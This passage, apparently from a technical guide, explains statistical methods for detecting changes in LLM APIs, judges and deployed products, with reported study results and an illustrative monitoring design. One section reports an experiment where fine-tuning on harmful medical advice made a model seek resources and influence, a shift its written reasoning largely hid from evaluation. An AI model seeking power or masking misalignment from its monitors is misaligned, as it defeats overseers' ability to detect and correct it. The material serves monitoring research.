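so the best CUSUM for this change adds up squared scores with an allowance of 1.46:

$$V_t = \max(0,\; V_{t-1} + z_t^2 - 1.46).$$

For the squared score, Lorden's approximation gives a delay of about 28 responses if false alarms come once in 500 responses, and about 52 if they come once in 100,000. The 28-response delay is close to the 31 responses that the spread-only chart needed in Li's 2017 simulations. But the squared score is a poor choice for Case 1, where its average rises only to 1.09 and a test of the mean needs about 950 responses instead of 43.

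For Cases 3 and 4, the operator can count scores below −4. On the normal baseline, such a score occurs about once in 31,600 responses. In both cases, 3.9 per cent of scores lie below −4, so an alarm set to trigger on the first such score does so after about 26 responses on average, and within 58 responses nine times out of ten. The KS test needs about 1,160 responses for Case 3 and 298 for Case 4, and a test of the plain mean cannot reliably detect Case 4.

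A product that serves 10,000 responses a day would still have a false alarm about every three days. Waiting for two scores below −4 within 100 responses reduces false alarms to about one in ten million responses, while the average delay only doubles, to about 52 responses.

### What a transformation costs

The operator must guess the form of the change in advance. The cut-off at −4 works well because the failures in Cases 3 and 4 cluster around −6. If they clustered around −3, only 16 per cent of them would fall below the cut-off, and the average wait would rise from 26 responses to 157. An operator who notices an unusual cluster in recent scores and then designs a flag for it has also searched over many functions, so the test needs a higher threshold or new data.

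The figure of one in 31,600 also depends on a normal tail, which real signals rarely have. If response lengths follow an exponential distribution, one reply in 148 is more than four standard deviations longer than average, so an alarm on every such reply would go off too often to be useful.

A baseline sample gives a safer estimate of the rate, but only if enough of its scores lie below the cut-off. If none of 5,000 baseline scores does, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,670 at 95 per cent confidence, or about six false alarms a day at 10,000 responses a day. The operator could instead choose a less extreme cut-off, with 25 of the 5,000 scores below it. In Case 3 the share below that cut-off would rise from 0.5 to about 4.5 per cent, still a ninefold increase.

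Judge scores with only a few grades may have no values four standard deviations from the mean, but a flag for the lowest grade serves the same purpose. Some flags detect a known type of fault, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English prompt.

### Log-probabilities from a single token

An operator can also choose a more informative measurement. Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor API endpoints, repeatedly sends the same short prompt and requests one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities describe much of the model's next-token distribution directly, whereas a sampled token is only one draw from it.

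Suppose a change lowers one token's probability from 50 to 49 per cent. If the operator can see only which tokens the model produces, a test of the mean needs about 9,600 of them. The same change lowers the token's log-probability by about 0.02. If the log-probability normally has a standard deviation of 0.02, four responses are enough for the expected change to reach the critical value.

The method averages each token's log-probability over two sets of responses and computes

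$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\mathrm{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\mathrm{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method substitutes the lowest log-probability in that list. A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and measures how often chance alone produces a value as large as $S$.

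The statistic depends only on averages, so the method is a mean-shift detector applied to several signals at once. Because those signals describe the distribution of the first token, the detector can detect many different changes in that distribution.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They made each version by fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples), removing some of its parameters or adding noise to them. They compared the method with an MMD test on sampled text and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

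| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| MMD on sampled text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the methods may not differ in accuracy, but they clearly differ in cost. Log-probability tracking also detected much smaller changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one parameter in 1,000 had been removed, while MMD on text reached that level only when about half had been removed.

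These results do not show that comparing averages is better than comparing distributions, because the methods also used different signals, with one comparing average log-probabilities and the other applying MMD to text. A fair comparison would run both statistics on the same log-probabilities. The algebra test also compared averages, but it used different prompts and less random sampling than the MMD test, so it does not isolate the effect of the statistic either.

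When monitoring live endpoints, the detector compared each window of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. It raised an alarm only if its statistic exceeded 1.0 and rose sharply above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year on Fireworks endpoints to none on OpenAI's in a combined 6.9 years of observation. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and another was probably a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

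The method works only on the minority of endpoints that return log-probabilities. It can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner. An alarm shows that the model's output distribution has changed, but not whether the replies have become worse.

### Model Equality Testing

The MMD test in that comparison came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It needs only the text of the responses. The operator sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the API, then compares the two sets of completions with a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

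$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length. With this kernel, MMD compares averages. Each average is the share of completions with a particular token at a particular position, and the squared MMD adds up the squared differences in these shares between the two samples. The test therefore cannot detect a change in which tokens occur together if each token's share at each position stays the same.

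Gao and colleagues accepted this blind spot because the simpler kernel works better on small samples. A kernel that matches only identical completions can detect any difference with enough data, but a small sample of long texts may contain no identical pairs.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. The simulated changes included quantisation and watermarking (which biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text). Power was much lower for the smallest reduction in numerical precision.

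They then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One endpoint was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Larger distances tended to accompany larger differences in accuracy on a coding task, but the relationship was only moderate ($R^2 = 0.39$).

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get much more information from text alone by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely. The method samples at temperature zero, where a model normally picks its most likely token every time. On a border input, the choice varies between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model picks the same token every time.

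For two tokens, the probability of choosing the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that the model gives them and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose an update moves $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 0.5 to only 0.5025, and a test of the mean needs more than 150,000 samples. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to more than 0.9999, and a handful of samples shows the difference.

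Rounding and small fluctuations in the computation make ties fairly easy to find, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Chauvin and colleagues sent single-token prompts three times each to 131 endpoints and kept those that gave more than one answer as border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76 per cent of endpoints. A border input for one model usually doesn't work for another, so the operator needs to search again after each confirmed change.

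The detector stores 50 reference samples for each of five prompts and later takes three new samples of each. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. Its statistic is the average of these distances. Using several prompts is important because samples can look different by chance. If two tokens are still equally likely on each prompt, three new samples of one prompt will all show the same token 25 per cent of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000.

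On altered versions of nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best text-only alternative, an MMD test at temperature zero, reached 0.61, and it reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The log-probability study used a different set of models, but this result suggests that the low score of 0.670 there was due in large part to the choice of signal and not only to MMD.

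In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirection from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Like methods based on log-probabilities, this one does not measure whether a change matters to users.

### A learned function of a behaviour score

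Operators who care about a particular behaviour can start from a score for it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the original and the current model and give both replies a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Instead of fixing a transformation in advance, they train a small neural network $\phi$ to make the difference between the two models' scores as useful as possible for a betting test. Wealth changes by the rule

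$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b_t$ is the original model's score, $b'_t$ is the current model's score and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for small changes. The network may learn only from earlier scores. If no permitted function has averages that differ by more than $\epsilon$, the expected factor is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$, which never exceeds 1. The test therefore has the same anytime-valid limit on false alarms as other betting tests.

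To evaluate the test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to weaken their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80 per cent of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. False-alarm rates on unchanged models stayed below 5 per cent.

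A second experiment set the tolerance to the difference that few-shot prompting (adding worked examples to the prompt) made to Llama 3's translation scores. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples.

These experiments do not show how much the learned function adds. In the seven Llama 3 variants compared in detail for toxicity, the average score moved together with two measures of the whole distribution, so a test of the plain average might have worked too. A change like Case 2 would be a better test of the function's value. The design also requires the original model's replies to the same prompts, so if a provider has replaced that model, the operator can use only replies stored beforehand. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular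 phrase activates.

### Reasoning can hide a change from the signal

How the operator runs the model can also determine whether a change affects the signal. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the model 30 questions, each in six wordings, to see whether it would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed. He tested it both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

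The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75 per cent harmful data, the model looked almost unchanged with reasoning on but had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. In a separate run with the same proportion of harmful data, even a little reasoning hid most of the drift, with a shift of 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it.

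Kaplan also took measurements inside the model. When 75 per cent of the training data was harmful, a measure related to power-seeking had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value at 100 per cent. This supports the view that the model had changed in a way its answers did not show. However, training on correct advice alone also moved the measure, so it was not specific to harm.

Having a judge grade the answers in more detail, from 1 to 7, did not solve the problem. The model trained on correct advice received the top grade 97 per cent of the time, and the model trained on 75 per cent harmful data averaged only 0.02 lower. A distribution-shift detector would probably have found little as well, because the scores were so similar. Switching off reasoning for some test prompts gives either kind of detector a larger change to find.

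The choice of questions also affects whether a change moves the average. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though the scores for some behaviours did. Kaplan therefore tracked each kind separately. He also checked the measurement by sampling every model version twice. On the resource-seeking questions, the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average, and only 2 of 40 comparisons were significant, as expected by chance.

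The 30 questions could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points with reasoning on, but needed a drift of about 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, because the answers varied more. That loss of precision is small compared with the 30-point change that turning reasoning off revealed. The study covers only two small models and drift that Kaplan induced deliberately, so it does not show how often reasoning hides drift in larger deployed models.

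### Learning what to average

If the operator cannot guess the form of a change, a program can try to learn it from the data. The simplest approach is to learn from one part of the data and test on the rest. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) learns a witness function from the first part and compares its averages on the second. An ordinary test of the mean is valid because the second part played no role in choosing the function. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that testing a classifier's accuracy is a special case, where the function is the classifier's yes-or-no output. A continuous output can give the test more power.

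Splitting the data in this way is wasteful in a stream. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use each new response first to test the current function and then to improve the next one. Before response $X_t$ arrives, their program estimates from earlier responses when a change might have occurred. It trains a classifier to tell the responses before that point from those after it, and the classifier's output becomes the function $f_t$. The program compares the value of this function on the new response with its average over a calibration set $Z_1,\ldots,Z_m$ of normal responses:

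$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i).$$

It then updates the evidence for a change,

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The added 1 starts a new bet at every response, as in the restarted martingales for late changes. An alarm comes when $M_t$ reaches a threshold, and a threshold of 1,000 aims for at least 1,000 responses between false alarms on average.

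The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, and it assumes independent responses. The learning step must also have no access to the calibration set or to the returns $r_t$, because it could then exploit accidental features of that set. In the experiments, calibration sets of only 30 items gave adequate control of false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of representing the data for the classifier. One version used embeddings. Another used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the texts, so the monitor could track the share of "yes" answers. An ensemble averaged the evidence from the two.

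In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The version with proposed questions detected the change faster than every monitor except one given the true direction of the shift in advance, which was only slightly faster. The question it learned was whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor that measured similarity to a description of the correct topic was slow, so knowing what will change is not enough if the signal measures it badly.

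The third test used notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, and the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The embedding version and the ensemble detected the change fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The question-based version was slower but easier to interpret. It showed that doctors restructured the drafts and removed unnecessary text less often after the update, which matched what many of them reported.

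All the learned monitors were faster than the fixed ones on the doctors' notes. But the fixed ones were conformal tests that each followed a single score, so the comparison does not show whether learning a function is better than using MMD. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose a question about something that merely changed at the same time as the real cause.

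## Running both kinds of detector and reading their alarms

An operator who cannot predict what kind of change will come next can run several detectors on the same signal. Factories have long done this with two control charts, one for the average and one for the spread.

### A chart for the average beside a chart for the spread

For each window of $n$ responses, the operator plots the average $\bar z$ and the standard deviation

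$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

For a standardised normal signal, $s$ is usually close to 1, and its control limits are roughly $1 \pm 3/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. With windows of 50 responses, the limits are 0.70 and 1.30. In Case 2, where the standard deviation rises to 1.5, $s$ exceeds its upper limit in about nine windows in ten, while the window average falls outside its limits of ±0.42 in only about one window in 20.

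A textbook from Open Oregon advises checking the spread chart first, and the mean chart only if the spread is under control, because a wider spread can also set off the mean chart.

The pair can still miss a change in shape. Suppose judge scores split into two equal groups centred on −0.9 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.44. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 0 and 1, but the KS distance from the baseline is about 0.10, so a KS test reaches its critical value at about 170 responses. A whole-distribution test is worth adding to catch such changes.

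### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Three independent tests at the 5 per cent level raise at least one false alarm on 14 per cent of unchanged samples. To keep the total at $\alpha$ with $m$ detectors, the operator can divide it equally, as for repeated tests. This Bonferroni correction gives each detector a level of

$$\frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

This works under any dependence between the detectors, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the detectors are independent, the Šidák correction allows each a slightly higher level:

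$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}.$$

For three detectors and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections set each detector's level at 1.67 and 1.70 per cent respectively. The difference changes power by less than half a percentage point. Detectors that use the same scores are not independent, so Bonferroni, which does not require independence, is the natural choice.

The next table shows what the division costs in a single test with a fully known baseline.

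| Detector and change | Responses | Power at 5% | Power at 1.67% | Responses needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Case 1 | 88 | 80% | 66% | 117 |
| Squared scores, Case 2 | 18 | 80% | 68% | 25 |
| KS, Case 1 | 130 | about 80% | about 67% | about 170 |

Each detector loses 12 to 14 points of power, and collecting 30 to 40 per cent more responses restores it. The shares need not be equal. An operator who mainly fears a general decline could give the mean test 3 per cent and the other two 1 per cent each, which raises the mean test's power in the first row to 74 per cent. Calibrating all three together on simulated streams can recover some of the lost power, because detectors that share data often raise false alarms on the same streams.

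### SHIFT-JEV: three detectors on the same decisions

*SHIFT-JEV* monitors a model's choices, such as the topic it picks for a news story, with CUSUM, a KS test on windows of 25 decisions, and a chi-squared test on windows of 50. The chi-squared test counts how often the model predicts each label and compares the counts $O_i$ with the expected counts $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

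The researchers set each threshold on 200 simulated unchanged streams, aiming for false alarms on at most 5 per cent of them. Each test stream had 200 normal decisions followed by 200 in which some or all of the inputs came from a changed source. The table gives the share of streams detected when all of those later inputs came from the changed source, with the mean number of decisions before detection in brackets. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-0.6B and the second for the larger Qwen3-4B. The risk score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong.

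| Detector and signal | New subject area | Requests outside the listed options | Changed label frequencies | Altered option list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, risk score | 99% (6); 97% (13) | 100% (7); 98% (2) | 0%; 0% | 36% (57); 20% (99) | 7%; 3% |
| KS, risk score | 97% (13); 99% (16) | 100% (16); 96% (10) | 0%; 0% | 31% (90); 33% (127) | 3%; 7% |
| CUSUM, embedding distance | 97% (12); 98% (11) | 98% (7); 98% (6) | 0%; 0% | 1% (90); 0% | 6%; 5% |
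| Chi-squared, predicted labels | 97% (10); 94% (10) | 94% (10); 98% (10) | 95% (37); 99% (36) | 70% (96); 64% (89) | 6%; 10% |

The first two rows compare a mean-shift detector (CUSUM) with a distribution-shift detector (the KS test) on the same signal. Both detectors found about the same share of the large changes. CUSUM was faster in every comparison, partly because the KS test ran only once every five decisions.

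Both missed every change in label frequencies. In those streams, some news categories became far more common than others, but each story looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before, so the risk score stayed the same. The chi-squared test succeeded because it used the predicted labels. A CUSUM on a flag for one of the categories that had become common would probably have worked too. When only half the later decisions came from the changed source, the chi-squared test still detected the change in 80 and 86 per cent of streams.

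The researchers recommend running the label test with a CUSUM on embedding distance, but they gave each detector its own 5 per cent false-alarm budget instead of splitting one budget between them. Based on the observed rates, the pair would raise a false alarm on 6 to 12 per cent of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 10 to 15 per cent for the larger one. The shifts were artificial and the streams short, so rates on real traffic could differ.

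After an alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* automatically lowers the maximum estimated risk at which the model will answer. For the smaller model on general-knowledge questions, 44 per cent of streams had an error rate above 10 per cent, compared with 98 per cent under a simpler system that did not react to alarms. On requests outside the listed options, the share was higher with *SHIFT-JEV*, at 38 per cent compared with 20 per cent. A fixed response can therefore make results worse when it does not suit the cause of the alarm.

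### What an engineer can learn from each alarm

An alarm from a mean-shift detector gives the direction of a change and an estimate of its size. If the average of the 100 responses after a change is 0.3 standard deviations below the baseline, the true fall is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. Estimates from the responses that triggered the alarm tend to be too large, because the alarm goes off when their deviations happen to be large, so responses collected after the alarm give a less biased estimate.

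A KS distance of 0.1 has no direction, and the same value can result from a lower average, a wider spread or a split into two groups. Comparing quantiles usually shows which of these happened. Here are the quantiles for the four cases:

| | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.33 | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Case 1 | −2.63 | −1.58 | −0.30 | 0.98 | 2.03 |
| Case 2 | −3.49 | −1.92 | 0 | 1.92 | 3.49 |
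| Case 3 | −6.67 | −1.53 | −0.05 | 1.26 | 2.31 |
| Case 4 | −6.67 | −1.28 | 0.20 | 1.51 | 2.56 |

In Case 1 every quantile falls by the same amount, and in Case 2 they move apart symmetrically. The 1 per cent quantile reveals the failures in Cases 3 and 4, but it is noisy because only about ten of every 1,000 responses lie below it.

If only the mean detector raises an alarm, the likely causes are a small shift in all the scores, as in Case 1, or a few severe failures, as in Case 3. The engineer should look at the lowest scores first. If the 1 per cent quantile has dropped and the median has not, reading the lowest-scoring responses will probably reveal the fault. If all the quantiles have moved together, the judge may have become stricter, so it is better to check the judge next.

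An alarm from the distribution detector alone suggests that the scores have become more or less spread out, that the mix of requests has changed, or that gains on some requests have offset losses on others. A change in the judge can also cause this pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals, and the new version gave a single score to 93 per cent of them. If that score is close to the old average, a mean chart may not detect the change. After comparing quantiles, the engineer should compare each type of request with its own baseline to distinguish a new mix of requests from a change within one type.

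Alarms from both detectors usually mean a large change. The model may have a new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists two other possible causes, edits to a prompt template and edits to the documents that the system retrieves. Bajaj adds a further cause, longer prompts, which can lower output quality. The engineer can compare the CUSUM's estimate of when the change began with the release log. If nothing in the log matches, the next step is to run a fixed set of prompts.

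A small uniform shift may trigger the mean detector first and the KS test days later, after more data have accumulated, so the first alarm alone is weak evidence about the cause.

### Fixed prompts hold the requests constant

Sending the same test prompts every day rules out users' requests as the cause of a change in the replies, but the cause could still be the model, the software around it or the hardware. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to separate these causes in their log-probability tracking. An operator can narrow the search by sending the prompts twice, once through the whole product and once directly to the provider's API. If only the replies from the product change, the cause is probably the operator's own system prompt, retrieval or code.

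Fixed prompts also allow a comparison request by request. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or refusing:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. In the earlier example where the overall refusal rate stayed at 9.9 per cent, at least 9 per cent of the outcomes would differ on a test set with the same mix of requests.

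Some disagreement is normal, because a model that refuses a request 10 per cent of the time will give different outcomes in 18 per cent of paired runs. The operator should therefore run the old version twice to measure the usual level. *RADE* notes that the statistic misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

A fixed set covers only the requests someone thought to include. *RADE* recommends also testing each update on a fresh set of shifted requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) recommends grouping tests by kind of risk, and reports exploratory evidence that this finds regressions that overall measures miss.

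### Human-labelled anchors reveal a changed judge

If the judge changes, its scores for the fixed prompts change too, even when the replies are the same. Li solves this with *anchors*, a fixed set of responses that people have already graded. Because the set is fixed, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human grades.

At every fifth position in the stream, the current judge re-scores an anchor drawn at random from a set of 200. If its score is $y$ and the human grade is $h$, both between 0 and 1, Li rescales the gap to

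$$\tilde g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

and runs betting tests on its average, one for each grading criterion and direction. With five criteria and a budget of 10 per cent, there are ten tests, and Bonferroni requires the wealth in one of them to reach 100. The monitor of response quality has a separate 10 per cent budget, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 per cent.

A rule then combines the two alarms. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or within a set number of responses after it (the guard window). Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the quality scores and may trigger the quality alarm first.

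Li tested the rule on 120 streams of assistant responses in which a real change of prompt had made the judge stricter. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 streams with a guard window of 50 responses, and in 10 with a window of 300. On summaries, where the judge's scores fell further, the longer window reduced the errors from 5 to none. Having enough anchors matters more than the length of the guard window. In a simulated judge change, the rule made the same error in 48 of 60 streams with 50 anchors and a re-score every 20 responses, but in none with the usual 200 anchors and more frequent re-scoring.

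The betting tests raised false alarms on 3 per cent of unchanged streams. On the same anchor scores, the repeated rolling test described earlier raised them on 75 per cent of the assistant-response streams and 67 per cent of the summary streams.

The anchor method tracks average scores, so it can miss a judge change that raises some scores and lowers others by a similar amount. Li's two Gemini judges had almost the same average score for correctness, but their scores matched on only about 70 per cent of the responses. Comparing old and new scores item by item would reveal more, provided the operator first measures how often the same judge gives the same response a different score.

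The rule also identifies the judge as the cause when the judge and the product change together, so an operator should recheck quality once the judge is stable again. Anchors cannot reveal the problem that *PromptOps* describes, where an unchanged judge's grades match human grades less often on new kinds of cases. Detecting that requires human grades for recent responses.

### Separating a change in inputs from a change in function

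Fixed prompts cannot show how much of a change in live traffic comes from new requests. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, separates a change in the inputs $X$ from a change in how the outcome $Y$ depends on them. The method trains two classifiers to tell an old window of data from a recent one. One sees only the inputs, and the other sees the inputs and outcomes together. If outcomes help to tell the windows apart even after accounting for the inputs, the relationship has changed. In the language of information theory, with $Z$ for the window that a data point comes from,

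$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs. The second is zero if the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. When almost no inputs in one window resemble those in the other, the data cannot be used to tell whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, so the monitor reports the windows as incomparable.

In 40 runs on artificial data streams, the monitor raised no false alarms, detected every change and correctly identified the type of each one. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9 per cent. The delays were long, from 500 to 1,650 observations. A detector that saw only inputs missed every change in the relationship. Distinguishing the types of change also saved work, because retraining after a pure input change used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.002.

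Oda did not test language models, but an operator could use an embedding of the request as the input and a judge score as the outcome. Using a judge score would avoid the wait for human labels, which delayed detection of functional changes in Oda's tests. But a change in the judge would look like a change in the model, so the operator would still need anchors.

### An illustrative design for 10,000 responses a day

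The design below is an untested illustration. It assumes a product that serves 10,000 responses a day and a judge that scores 500 of them, at most one per conversation. The baseline is 7,000 scores from two normal weeks. The operator accepts a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks, or roughly one false alarm every 40 weeks, and divides that 10 per cent equally among four detectors, so each is allowed 2.5 per cent.

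| Signal | Detector | Window | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | CUSUM, $k = 0.15$ | None; evidence accumulates | Sum above 35 |
| Judge score | Standard deviation | One day, 500 scores | Below 0.89 or above 1.11 |
| Judge score | KS, tested daily | Two days, 1,000 scores | Distance above 0.066 |
| Judge's gap to human grades, 100 re-scored anchors a day | Two betting tests on the average, one per direction | None; evidence accumulates | Wealth of 80 |

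Each evening, the program subtracts the baseline average for that weekday from the day's scores and processes them in random order, so the daily cycle does not trigger the CUSUM. The limits assume independent, normally distributed scores and are only starting values. The operator should test them on unchanged data and on data with artificial changes before relying on them.

The program also sends 100 fixed prompts a day and stores the replies, along with each live request's type, language and server. These records don't trigger alarms, so they need no share of the budget. After an alarm, the engineer checks the anchors first, then the replies to the fixed prompts, then the mix of requests. All this takes about 700 judge calls a day, 7 per cent of the cost of scoring every response.

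Under these assumptions, the CUSUM detects Case 1 after about 220 scores, so it would usually raise an alarm on the first evening. The standard deviation would reveal Cases 2, 3 and 4 on the first full day. The KS test would probably find the split into two groups on the second day, when its window holds only new scores.

A fault that severely damages 0.8 per cent of responses adds about four failures to a day's sample, which pushes the standard deviation past its limit on more than half of days. If the scores of the same share of responses fall by only one standard deviation, the average drops by just 0.008 standard deviations, and the design will almost certainly miss the fault. To catch it, the operator would have to monitor the affected slice separately.
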